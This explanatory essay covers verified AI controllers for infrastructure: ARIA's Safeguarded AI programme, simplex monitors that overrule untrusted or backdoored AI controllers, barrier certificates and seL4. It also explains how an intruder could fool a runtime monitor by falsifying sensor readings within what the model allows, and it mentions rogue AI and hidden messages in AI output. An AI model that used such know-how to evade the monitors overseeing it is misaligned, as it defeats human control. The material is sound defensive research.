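# Verified AI Controllers as a Defence of Critical Infrastructure

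## The argument and where it comes from

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot go without for long, such as power grids, water networks, transport and supply chains. Computers run much of the physical equipment in these systems, so an attacker on another continent who takes over the computers can sometimes cut off electricity or contaminate a water supply. Some AI safety researchers propose defending infrastructure with verified controllers, which are control systems whose designers have proved, under stated assumptions, that their behaviour meets a safety specification. A verified controller may itself be an AI system. These researchers argue that a society that ran its essential services on such controllers would be harder to attack, even for AI systems that have no safety guarantees.

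The proposal grew out of guaranteed safe AI, an approach in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach, and its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The guarantee depends on three parts, which the balancing of an electricity grid illustrates. Balancing means matching generation to demand from moment to moment. When the two differ, the grid's frequency moves away from its set value (50 hertz in Britain), and a large enough deviation shuts down generators and cuts off customers' power.

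The world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. If the controller orders a battery to discharge, for example, the model gives the range of frequencies that can follow. The safety specification formally defines which outcomes are unacceptable, or how improbable they must be. It might require that the chance of the frequency straying by more than half a hertz in the next hour stay below one in a million. The verifier is the procedure that checks that the controller meets the specification, relative to the world model.

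The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model". If the model leaves out something that happens on real grids, such as the loss of two power stations at once, even a flawless proof may not prevent a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. A model that allows for everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is called a sound overapproximation, and anything proved safe in it is safe in reality. The strongest guarantee is a proof that no violation ever happens in the model. A weaker one is an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and the weakest is an estimate of such a bound, which becomes trustworthy only as the computation runs longer.

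The paper objects that testing, the usual alternative, covers only the situations testers think of. This matters for defence in particular because attackers look for the situations testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory to work from.

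### What makes a domain bounded

The approach needs a bounded domain, meaning a field of use that is limited enough, and whose relevant behaviour is understood well enough, for someone to model it. Nobody in this debate proposes to model the whole world in enough detail to prove things about it. The most concrete criteria come from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding "thesis" of ARIA's programme of that name, lists seven properties of a good early application. Three of them concern whether anyone can model the domain and judge the result.

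The domain should be known in principle, meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it, and that its difficulty lies in the number of parts involved. It should also be predictable in principle, so that small differences in the starting conditions do not make forecasts unreliable. Finally, operators should already use some method, even an approximate or costly one, as a baseline for judging a new controller. Grid balancing does well on all three criteria. The physics of power flow is long settled, and grid operators already forecast demand and dispatch power stations around the clock.

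The other four properties concern whether a demonstration would be feasible and worthwhile. The problem should come in graded sizes, from almost trivial to too large to solve at present. Distrust of unreliable AI should be the current obstacle to its adoption. Biased data should not distort the model, and mastering the problem should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. None of the seven concerns whether anyone is attacking the domain, or whether an attacker shut out of it could attack something else. Dalrymple was looking for places to show that the method works, which need not be the places where hardening (changing a system so that attacks on it succeed less often or do less damage) would help most.

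Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper who later took over the ARIA programme, described what falls outside the approach's scope in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She excluded chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it formally. She also excluded problems that depend on what individual people do, unless the individuals average out. The grid meets this exception. No one can say when a particular household will switch on its kettle, but the total demand of ten million households is smooth enough to forecast, and a balancing controller mostly needs the total. An attacker's actions do not average out and cannot be forecast this way, so a modeller who wants a proof that covers attacks has to allow for anything the attacker might be able to do.

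The edge of the bounded region is unclear even in ARIA's own documents. Dalrymple's list of areas under consideration included epidemics, robots that work among people, and weather prediction, the textbook case of sensitivity to starting conditions. The revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), put weather and epidemics under a separate heading of scientific modelling, where Ammann expects that verification may have to check a model's consistency rather than its correctness. An operator who must decide whether to close a valve learns much less from knowing that a model is consistent than from knowing that it is correct.

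### The defensive argument

A guarantee can make a powerful AI system safe to use. In Dalrymple's scheme, the system may act only within limits that a "gatekeeper" has checked by proof, but this works only where a developer agrees to install one. A guarantee can also make the infrastructure being controlled, such as a power grid, harder for anyone to break. The defensive argument relies on this second benefit, which protects the grid's customers even from people who have not agreed to any safeguards.

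Dalrymple intended both benefits from the start. He wrote in the 2024 thesis that success would mean "building up large-scale civilisational resilience" and would reduce humanity's vulnerability to future rogue AIs (systems that act against human interests and outside human control) to an acceptable level. Ammann explains the reasoning more fully in her 2025 post. If verified systems protect power, water, transport and supply chains, a rogue person or AI has fewer ways to cause large-scale havoc, and societies remain able to steer through the arrival of more advanced AI. She adds that she does not consider this a cure for AI risk in general.

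Neither of them sets the argument out as a list. Written as one, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Engineers can prove controllers safe in bounded domains, and the controllers perform well enough for operators to want them.
2. The proofs hold against attackers as well as against breakdowns and bad luck.
3. Enough infrastructure adopts the controllers in time, before unrestricted AI (general-purpose AI that acts in the open world without a formal guarantee) can do catastrophic damage.
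4. Attackers cannot simply go elsewhere and do comparable harm.
5. The remaining danger is therefore tolerable.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. A proof about grid balancing will usually assume that sensor readings are honest and that commands arrive as the controller sent them, and intruders break assumptions of that kind. Dalrymple's thesis asked researchers to concentrate, within the programme, on harm "caused from within the system itself". That is a sensible concern for an AI controller, but it leaves out intruders. Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, explained in a comment on Ammann's post that defending against them requires a threat model, a stated list of what the defenders assume an attacker can and cannot do. If attackers can enter only through the designed digital channels, proofs about the software are enough. If they can reach the equipment itself, the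 defenders also need models of the physical device, and proofs against a class of adversary that goes beyond today's common practice.

The premise about adoption combines a quantity with a deadline. Dalrymple supplied figures for the deadline (under fifteen years) and for the economic return in the meantime (more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI would yield). Both are inputs to a game-theoretic model of whether rival powers would agree to wait. His statement of the plan gives no figure for the "acceptable" level of risk. The conclusion that the remaining danger is tolerable therefore has no threshold, and two people could agree on every fact about infrastructure security and still disagree about that conclusion.

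The difficulty for premise 4 is target substitution, in which an attacker moves from a protected target to a less protected one. Ammann answers that each application may be narrow, but the workflow that produces them is general, so many narrow applications could add up to wide cover. This leaves open how wide the cover must be. ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals said that a defender has to close off every way in, while an attacker can do great damage after finding one that works. ARIA gives this as a reason to prove software correct instead of patching it, but it is also a reason to doubt that a few proven components help much if the components around them stay the same.

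Some dangers, such as an AI system manipulating people, do not pass through infrastructure. Ammann includes the ability to model and exploit human psychology among the capabilities that guaranteed safe AI is meant to handle, but an AI system would manipulate people mainly through natural language, a domain she excludes. One commenter on her post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Her reply to the worry about hidden messages in an AI's output suggests the likely answer. The defender can require the AI either to give the single provably correct solution or to decline, which leaves it at most one bit with which to influence anyone. This works only for an AI that the defender controls.

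### What opponents deny

The opposing view is that gains in a few domains cannot offset unrestricted general AI everywhere else. People who hold this view can accept that engineers will prove the controllers safe, that the proofs will survive attack, and that utilities will install the controllers on time. They reject premise 4, and therefore the conclusion. Other critics reject the argument at a much earlier step.

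In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length, Andrew Dickson rejects premise 1 for anything physical because a proof concerns a simplified representation of the world. For the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, the formal guarantee was that the onboard software would run as designed, and nobody had proved anything about the landing. He also rejects premise 2, since a buyer has no straightforward way to know that a machine matches the one in the proof and is free of back doors and manufacturing defects. He expects AI to help with finding proofs but doubts that it will help soon enough with the harder work of writing models and specifications, which would come too late if it had to wait for superintelligent AI.

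Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A claim that the temperature in a system stays below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the actual temperature, and a safety proof often needs only a limit like this. This answers the complaint that models are simplified, but somebody still has to establish that the limit holds in the real plant, through measurement and engineering judgement, as engineers do now. To address doubts about the machine, she proposes cryptographic authentication that ties a proof to a particular device, and concedes that buyers would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

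Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape and declined an offer of co-authorship, complained in the same thread that advocates of the approach speak of well-understood closed domains when discussing feasibility, but of rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when discussing importance. He acknowledged that these are often different advocates. He also called it "risible" to claim that researchers will produce useful sound models or verify non-trivial safety properties, and argued that a runtime monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection to monitors fails because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. His first complaint is harder to answer. Advocates of the defensive argument can reply that closed domains are important in themselves because a hostile AI would do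 its damage there, but they then have to show that the damage would not happen elsewhere.

Participants in the thread also debated whether secure software counts as AI safety. One thought better security would be welcome but denied that it was "really an AI safety agenda". Another answered that AI companies cannot at present stop a determined state from stealing their models, so a thief could use a careful developer's work for other ends. If that is right, the AI companies themselves may be the most valuable thing to secure, ahead of the grid.

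### Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2026

ARIA funded a programme based on the argument, and has since changed the programme in ways that alter which premises it can test. Dalrymple published the first version of the thesis in February 2024. The programme began in mid-2024 with a budget of £59m and three strands of work: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train controllers that satisfy such proofs, and applications. Dalrymple wanted it to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, using a system that improved on existing operations in both performance and robustness. His first example was electricity balancing. He hoped such a demonstration would help produce a scientific consensus that would let rival powers agree to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

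The early awards followed this plan. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 projects on the theory of modelling languages alone. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised a February 2025 call in which the agency offered software developers a further £14.2m to build the tools. By April the agency had nine teams working on applications, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

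ARIA planned to award a single £18m grant for the machine-learning strand to one non-profit body, with applications due on 1 October 2025, but it never made the award. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and he now expected that many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop would arrive soon without it. He had also come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and Dalrymple quickly agreed.

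He also named a formally verified firewall as his new preferred demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires and now send many of them over the internet, where more and more people have the means to mount a sophisticated attack. A verified firewall would protect those connections, but verifying it would prove nothing about what the controller does with an authentic command. The demonstration would therefore support the premise about attackers but not the one about controllers.

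ARIA next changed the applications strand. It dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but let the existing projects run to completion. It explained that fast progress in frontier AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A plan to route dangerous AI through gatekeepers is much less useful if people can get the same AI without going through one. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, became its director.

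Ammann made the programme's change of aim explicit in her thesis of May 2026. She judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it. The £18m went to the tools. Cybersecurity became their first application, and energy, transport, telecommunications and supply chains are to follow as the tools mature. Ammann plans for large numbers of AI agents to write the proofs while a small trusted program checks them. The programme ends in late 2027, and she has left open whether to issue another call for applications that year. She has also not settled whether developers will still be able to steer frontier models through 2030.

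ARIA opened its first cybersecurity call the same month. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay written from inside the agency, said £20m was on offer and asked whether AI-assisted proof was ready for an effort on the scale of Y2K, the late-1990s campaign to correct date errors in the world's computers. Innovate UK Business Connect listed awards of £2.5m to £3.5m for each team that builds and verifies a component, and £2m to £3m for a "red team" to attack the results. ARIA has since chosen eight projects and committed £22m to them, over a third of the programme's budget. It opened a rolling call for further teams on 4 September 2026. The first round's cut-off was set for 31 October, and ARIA planned to tell applicants the outcome on 30 November. It warned that it might make no awards in a given round.

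ARIA's examples of the eight projects are containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. With a red team paid to break what the others build, this kind of work can produce direct evidence on whether proofs hold against attackers. Evidence on whether anyone can prove a grid controller safe will have to come from the 2025 applications teams, a call that ARIA may issue in 2027, or work outside the programme.

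## What a proof about a controller covers

Verified controllers can defend infrastructure only if engineers can prove properties of controllers large enough to be useful, and if those proofs still apply while an intruder is at work. Both conditions depend on what the proof covers, which is usually not the AI. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for AI that helps to run physical equipment, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that formal verification scales badly to large neural networks, and advise against making the AI model the part that everything else trusts. Engineers can let an unverified AI run the plant and prove properties of a smaller component that can overrule it.

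### Overruling an untrusted controller

The usual design for this is the simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues use in their scheme. The main controller, which may be an AI system, runs the plant, and nobody has proved anything about it. The backup is a simple controller with a proof that it keeps the plant safe. A monitor watches the plant and hands control to the backup when necessary.

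The monitor has to check whether the backup could still recover after the main controller's next command. If it checks only whether the next moment is safe, it will step in too late, because heavy objects take time to stop. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no backup could stop it in time.

In the original design, somebody has to prove the backup safe in advance. Control engineers have a standard method for plants with linear dynamics and linear safety limits, but no direct one for the rest. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the requirement. Their backup is as unproved as the main controller. It only drafts recovery plans, and the monitor checks each plan while the plant is running. Every time step goes like this:

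1. The main controller reads the state of the plant and proposes one command.
2. The backup takes that command and adds a plan for what to do afterwards, such as "then close the inlet and keep it closed".
3. The monitor uses the world model to compute every state that the whole sequence could lead to, under every disturbance the model allows.
4. If all those states are acceptable, including the ones that follow when the plan's last command repeats for ever, the monitor stores the plan and sends its opening command (the main controller's) to the plant.
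5. If any state is unacceptable, or the check does not finish in time, the monitor discards the new plan and sends the next command from the plan already in store.

The monitor passes on a command from the main controller only if it has found a way to recover afterwards. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant then stays safe whatever the two controllers output. The proof is a short induction. The plant starts with a safe plan stored, and the monitor only replaces one safe plan with another, so there is always a safe plan to follow.

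This is very useful to a defender, because someone who hijacks the AI controller, or a supplier who hid a back door in it, gains only the power to propose commands. The protection against back doors matters because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, they can be cryptographically hard to find for anyone who does not know the trigger. The theorem holds whether the AI is buggy, stolen or hostile, but it depends on the monitor, the plan stored at the start, and the world model. Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model, and note that ordinary control theory does too.

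One test of the design used simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly straight at one another. The backup was a set of neural networks that encode a collision-avoidance system meant for two aircraft. With three aircraft and no monitor, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, no pair came closer than 1,602 feet, and the required separation was 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, which together have 240 state variables, the minimum separation was 1,500.5 feet. The monitor simulated a single predicted future in these runs, which is enough only if nothing disturbs the aircraft. In another test, seven robots had small errors in their measured positions and velocities, so the monitor had to compute a region of possible futures. This took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, so handling bounded sensor noise takes little computing time, at least in a system this simple.

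The design needs a state in which the plant can safely remain. A car can pull over and stop, aircraft can fly in circles that never meet, and a water tank's inlet can be shut for a while. A power grid has no such state, because switching everything off is the harm to be avoided. A backup for a grid has to keep controlling it competently for as long as the trouble lasts, so the grid is a much harder case than the car.

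A safety theorem alone doesn't show that a controller is useful, because a monitor that rejects every command from the AI satisfies it. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the AI keeps control if its commands always leave a way to recover, the backup always finds that way when there is one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real components will fall short of these conditions, which reduces performance but doesn't affect safety.

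### Barrier certificates

Proving that something stays safe for ever sounds as though it would take for ever. The usual way round this is a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state of the plant a score, with higher scores nearer to danger. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, set out the conditions. In the simplest version, x is the current state, f(x, u) is the state one step later when the input is u, and the designer picks three numbers γ ≤ δ < η such that:

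1. B(x) ≤ γ for every state x in which the plant may start;
2. B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state x;
3. whenever B(x) ≤ δ, B(f(x, u)) ≤ δ as well.

The plant starts with a score of at most δ, no single step can take it above δ, and every unsafe state scores more than δ, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state. Proving this doesn't require simulating the plant's future. Condition 3 must hold for every possible input u if u is a disturbance, but for only one if u is a control action, because the controller can choose it. Most real plants have both, so the controller needs an action that works against every disturbance.

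A hypothetical water tank, 5 m high, illustrates this. While the inlet is open, the level rises by at most 0.05 m a minute. A sensor measures the level once a minute, and the inlet takes 4 minutes to close. An AI decides when to fill the tank, and a monitor can overrule it by closing the inlet. The question is how high the level can get before the monitor must start closing the inlet to prevent an overflow.

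Suppose the controller starts closing the inlet at the first reading of 4.75 m or more. In the worst case, the level is just under 4.75 m at one reading, so the inlet stays open, and just under 4.80 m at the next reading a minute later. The water rises at most another 0.20 m during the 4 minutes the valve takes to close, so it stops just below the 5 m rim. The threshold is therefore 5 − 0.05 × (1 + 4) = 4.75 m, which allows for a rise of 0.05 m a minute during the one minute between readings and the four minutes of closing.

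The barrier certificate's proof does not refer to the AI. The score is the level plus 0.05 m for every minute the inlet would still need to close. This is the highest level the water can reach if the inlet starts closing now or is already closing. Levels are in whole centimetres and the tank overflows at 5.01 m, so γ and δ are 5.00 and η is 5.01. A tank that starts at 3 m with the inlet open scores 3.20, which meets condition 1, and any overflowing tank scores at least 5.01, which meets condition 2. Condition 3 has two cases. If the reading is 4.74 m or less, the inlet may stay open, and a minute later the level is at most 4.79 m and the score at most 4.99. If the reading is 4.75 m or more, the inlet is closing, so each minute adds at most 0.05 m of water and takes 0.05 m off the inflow still to come, and the score cannot rise.

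Real sensors are slightly inaccurate. If this one can be off by up to 0.1 m in either direction, the true level may be 0.1 m higher than the reading, so the switching point has to drop to 4.65 m. This restores the guarantee, but the water company loses 0.1 m of storage.

### What the specification counts as harm

The tank's specification was absolute, requiring that the level never exceed 5 m. A specification can also be probabilistic, as Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed out to a critic who thought advocates of the approach were promising failure rates of 0 per cent. For example, it might set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of harm that would not have occurred if the AI had done nothing.

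A cap like this has to specify a period. If it applies to each hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event in a year is about 58 per cent. If it applies to each plant for each year, a country with 1,000 such plants has roughly a one in ten chance of an event in any given year. Engineers cannot derive whether that is acceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that the risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation.

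The clause about the AI doing nothing causes more trouble. It keeps the controller from being blamed for a storm. But the tank with its inlet open would have overflowed if the AI had done nothing, so an AI that lets it overflow has caused no harm under the specification. The clause suits someone who mainly worries that the AI will do damage. A water company that wants protection from intruders needs a specification about the water level, whoever or whatever changes it.

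Attacks also make the probability in a guarantee hard to interpret. A modeller can estimate how often pumps fail from past records, but how often an intruder will get into a particular control room next year depends on who becomes interested in it and what they find out about its defences. It is more accurate to state the guarantee conditionally, as a limit on the chance of an overflow if the attacker can do only what the threat model lists.

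### Falsified sensors

Suppose an intruder gets into the network between the sensor and the monitor and subtracts 0.5 m from every reading. When the water reaches the rim, the monitor receives a reading of 4.50 m. That is 0.15 m below the switching point, so the inlet stays open and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, because it established only that the tank does not overflow if the readings are within 0.1 m of the true level.

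A larger error allowance does not stop an intruder who can change the sensor reading. Allowing for an error of 0.5 m instead of 0.1 m lowers the switching point to 4.25 m, but the intruder can then subtract a whole metre, or freeze the reading at 2 m so that no switching point above 2 m ever triggers. Lowering the switching point works for ordinary sensor error because that error does not grow in response to the allowance.

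The intruder can also raise the reading. If the monitor constantly receives a reading of 4.9 m, it keeps the inlet closed, the tank drains, and the town has no water. The safety theorem still holds, because it covers only overflow. Adding a minimum level to the specification does not help, because a controller that receives only a false reading cannot keep the real level between two limits. This may be the more worrying attack for a defender, because the safety mechanism causes the damage while doing exactly what its designers proved it would do.

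Engineers use data to bound random disturbances. If they test a few hundred sensors and find that the errors stay within 0.1 m, they can add some margin and reasonably expect the next sensor to behave like the others. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard reasoning about redundancy: if two components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/n². If the tank has two level sensors that each go wrong on one day in 1,000, both will go wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which isn't true if both signals pass through the same network switch, because someone who controls the switch can falsify both whenever they choose.

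An attacker can choose which of the tank proof's assumptions to break, so data about past disturbances don't help predict which will fail next. The attacker could falsify the readings or push the inflow above its assumed limit. If the attacker can start a second pump that doubles the inflow, the water rises 0.50 m instead of 0.25 m between the last harmless reading and the closing of the valve, and a switching point of 4.75 m, which is otherwise correct, lets the water rise 25 cm too high for the tank. Making the valve take 10 minutes to close would work just as well. The attacker may also be able to rewrite the monitor's own software. Verified operating systems, covered in the next section, are a defence against this.

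The proof is still useful because it gives the water company a complete list of what protection against overflow depends on: the inflow limit, the time between readings, the closing time, the sensor error, and whether the monitor works correctly. Testing the controller for a year without an overflow would reveal little about these dependencies. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such a list as a contract for every component, with entries for sensor quality and delay, and having the component report "unknown" or "degraded" when an entry no longer holds. A security team can then go through the list and ask who could change each item and from where.

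### Models and the world

Andrew Dickson objects that the guarantees in guaranteed safe AI concern models and not the world, and he is right about the tank. The proof covers only a level, a rate and a delay, so it cannot rule out a crack in the wall. The question is whether this makes the guarantee worthless or merely conditional.

The tank model is a sound overapproximation, the kind of model that Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on. Its 0.05 m a minute is only an upper limit, and a real tank can stay within it for as long as the tank is in use. Her reply holds up for ordinary faults and weather.

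Deliberate attack is a harsher test, and whether any useful guarantee survives it depends on what enforces each limit. A pipe of a certain width, fed by a pump of a certain power, can carry only so much water, and a remote intruder cannot widen it. The inflow limit therefore survives the attack if the designers based it on the pipe's capacity with every pump running, but not if they based it on the usual pump settings. Sensor error has no comparable physical limit, so once the intruder controls the signal, the only sound overapproximation is that the reading could be anything.

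A proof is still possible under that assumption, but only for a poor controller. Suppose a worker measures the level by hand and finds 3 m. A timer can then leave the inlet open for 36 minutes, start closing it, and keep it closed until someone measures again. No falsified reading can make the tank overflow, but the company would have to pay workers to measure the level by hand all day. Zac Hatfield-Dodds used the word "non-vacuous" to exclude impractical results like this when he complained that useful sound models are out of reach. For the tank, he is wrong about accidents, where the sound model gives a good controller, and closer to right about an attacker who controls the sensor.

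A simpler defence is to give the attacker less to control. A mechanical float that shuts the inlet at a fixed height has no network connection. With the float in place, the overapproximation can allow any digital reading and still rule out an overflow, provided the float works and nobody physically tampers with it. Much of the protection then comes from the float, and a proof helps by showing that it is sufficient and what height it should be set at.

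The other half of the reply is runtime monitoring, in which software compares the sensor readings with what the world model allows. It will catch a burst pipe, a stuck valve, or an intruder who fakes readings carelessly, for example by showing a half-metre drop between two readings in a tank that can only drain slowly.

The monitor compares readings with the model, so an intruder who has read the model and controls the readings can avoid detection by reporting only values the model allows. If the tank stands at 2.50 m and fills at the maximum rate of 0.05 m a minute, the intruder can report a rise of 0.04 m a minute. After 50 minutes the water is at the rim, but the reported level is 4.50 m, still below the switching point of 4.65 m, and the monitor detects no fault.

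A flow meter on the inlet would expose a falsified level reading, because the volume coming in would not match the reported rise. The intruder would then have to falsify the flow reading to match, and each further independent measurement would add to the work. This makes the system harder to attack, but the improvement comes from the number of separate things an attacker has to corrupt, which no proof about the controller increases. Operators also have to decide how the system should respond to a suspicious reading. If it closes the inlet, anyone who can produce suspicious readings can cut off the water.

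So Ammann's reply answers Dickson's objection for natural disturbances, but for disturbances caused by an opponent it does so only for limits the opponent cannot change. Someone has to inspect the pipes and cables to find out which limits those are.

### What researchers have verified so far

A tank with one valve is much simpler than a grid. Alavi and colleagues certified the largest of the three systems below. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) certifies much smaller networks in much more physical detail.

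| System | Property proved | Disturbances allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 13,659 coupled oscillators, connected like the PEGASE test grid (Alavi and colleagues) | Every angle can stay at or below 22.5 degrees, with no time limit | None |
| New England test grid, 39 buses and 10 generators (Albustami and colleagues) | All ten generator speeds stay within 0.5 Hz of normal for 2.5 seconds | A 2 per cent rise in load, within about 1 per cent of forecast |
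| Kundur two-area test grid, 4 generators (Albustami and colleagues) | Four bus voltages stay within 5 per cent of nominal for 1.5 seconds | The same |

(A bus is a junction of the grid, where lines, generators and loads meet.)

Alavi and colleagues handled a system of that size by using monotonicity, a property of some systems in which raising any quantity now never lowers any quantity later. The water tank is monotone because, with the same valve settings, more water now never means less water in an hour. In a monotone system, the worst case in any range of states is at the corner where every quantity is highest, so checking the corners covers all the states between them. They trained one neural network as the barrier certificate and another as the controller, which took 13,666 simulator runs and about 13 minutes. An older method that samples the whole space would have needed at least 2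 to the power of 13,659 runs.

The model is much simpler than a real grid. Each of its 13,659 states is a single angle, pulled towards the angles of its neighbours, and the controller has a separate input for each state, whereas many buses on real grids have no generator to act through. The controller also sets every input in the problem, so none of them can represent a storm or an intruder. The theorem further requires that any state higher than an unsafe one is also unsafe. That is true of overfilling a tank, but a grid's frequency can be too high or too low. (Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which might get round this, though with some drawbacks.) I think the result is evidence that size alone need not prevent a proof when the system has the right structure, but we can learn rather little from it about operating a grid.

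Albustami and colleagues keep the physics that the oscillator model drops, including the equations for how power flows through the network. They filter the existing controller's commands rather than switch to a backup. The filter changes each command as little as possible to keep a barrier condition satisfied. Offline, they also compute a bound on every state the grid could reach over a few seconds and check that it stays within the permitted band. This check takes about 8 minutes for 2.5 seconds of operation on the 39-bus grid. Earlier work of this kind had reached about 30 buses, without a safety filter in the loop. An attempt at a 140-bus grid did not finish in a practical time, because the computation needed to prepare the equations grows faster than the network does.

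They had meant the proof to cover any change in load within set limits on how fast it could change. For one of their voltage tests, those limits allowed a load to reach thousands of times its normal size within a second and a half, which no grid could survive and no real set of customers could produce. So they restricted the proof to small errors around a forecast, which they note is how utilities assess their safety margins. This is reasonable for forecast errors, but it leaves out an attacker who has taken over a large number of appliances or chargers and switches them on together.

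Their simulations included conditions that the certificate does not cover. When the load on the 39-bus grid rose by 15 per cent, the filter cut the worst voltage violation by more than four-fifths but could not remove it. When the load rose by 20 per cent, the grid collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter and survived the full 3.8 seconds with it, although voltages still left the permitted band. The filter was useful in both cases, but nobody could have proved the grid safe in either, because the generators' controls did not have enough room to respond. The theory also leaves out limiters, deadbands and protection logic, which are the parts of a grid that matter most when it is in trouble.

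When the filter may have to act during the period under study, Albustami and colleagues compute what the grid could do under any command within the filter's limits. This is promising for defence because the resulting certificate does not depend on the filter giving the right commands. It would hold even if an intruder had taken over the filter, provided that the limits stayed in force and the generators' own controls still measured their speeds correctly. However, tight limits also restrict the filter when it is working properly, and in the 15 and 20 per cent tests it had already reached them.

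## Securing the software beneath the controller

The monitor that protects the water tank shares a computer with other programs, one of which might serve a web page where engineers check the water level. If a flaw in that page lets an intruder take over the computer, the intruder can replace the monitor with a program that never closes the inlet. The tank can then overflow, because the proof that it cannot, though still correct, applies only to the original monitor.

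*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage took over an ordinary car in 2011 without touching it. A typical car contains between 30 and 100 small networked computers, which run parts such as the brakes, locks and radio. One of the researchers' four ways in was a song file that played perfectly on a PC but, in the car's CD player, overran the memory set aside for it and let them run their own code. From there they could replace the software on every computer in the car, including the one that controls the brakes. A proof that the anti-lock braking law was correct would not have protected the driver, because an attacker could replace the software that implemented it.

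### How a kernel keeps programs apart

The car was vulnerable because its CD player could reach its brakes. On a single computer, the operating system's kernel decides what each program can reach. The kernel itself has unrestricted access to the machine, and the Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, so a mistake in any of them may give an intruder the same access. A microkernel is a much smaller kernel that does only the jobs that need unrestricted access, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs.

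seL4, a microkernel from the Australian research group now called Trustworthy Systems, controls access with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that lets a program use one particular thing in one particular way. For the water tank, a designer could put the web page, the AI controller and the monitor in separate compartments. The monitor would hold the only capability for the valve. The AI would hold one for sending proposed commands to the monitor, and the web page would hold one for reading the level. An intruder who took over the web page could display false levels on it, but could not move the valve or alter the monitor.

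All of this depends on the kernel. The seL4 team proved that its C code does what its specification requires on every input, which rules out overruns like the one in the CD player. They also proved that programs cannot change anything their capabilities do not cover, and that a designer can configure the kernel so that information does not flow between compartments. Another proof shows that the compiled program behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

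Proving the kernel correct took much more work than writing it. Fisher and colleagues report about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and improving the proof tools took another nine. Ammann gives a somewhat higher total of about 27 person-years, for 9,300 lines. By either count, each thousand lines took between two and three person-years. The kernel was slightly slower at passing messages, taking 227 processor cycles compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel.

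One of the helicopter's computers in the trial described next ran 87,000 lines of code, which would take roughly 200 person-years to verify at that rate. The practical approach is to verify a kernel once, use it in many systems, and have it isolate the code that would be too much work to verify.

### The HACMS trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach from 2012 to 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme also covered ground vehicles, but the best-documented work is on two aircraft. One was a hobbyist's quadcopter, which researchers could modify and publish freely. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots.

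A red team of professional penetration testers first attacked the original vehicles, with six weeks of unrestricted access, including documentation and source code. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly it themselves. They compromised the helicopter in less than an hour because of configuration and memory errors in components from outside suppliers, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

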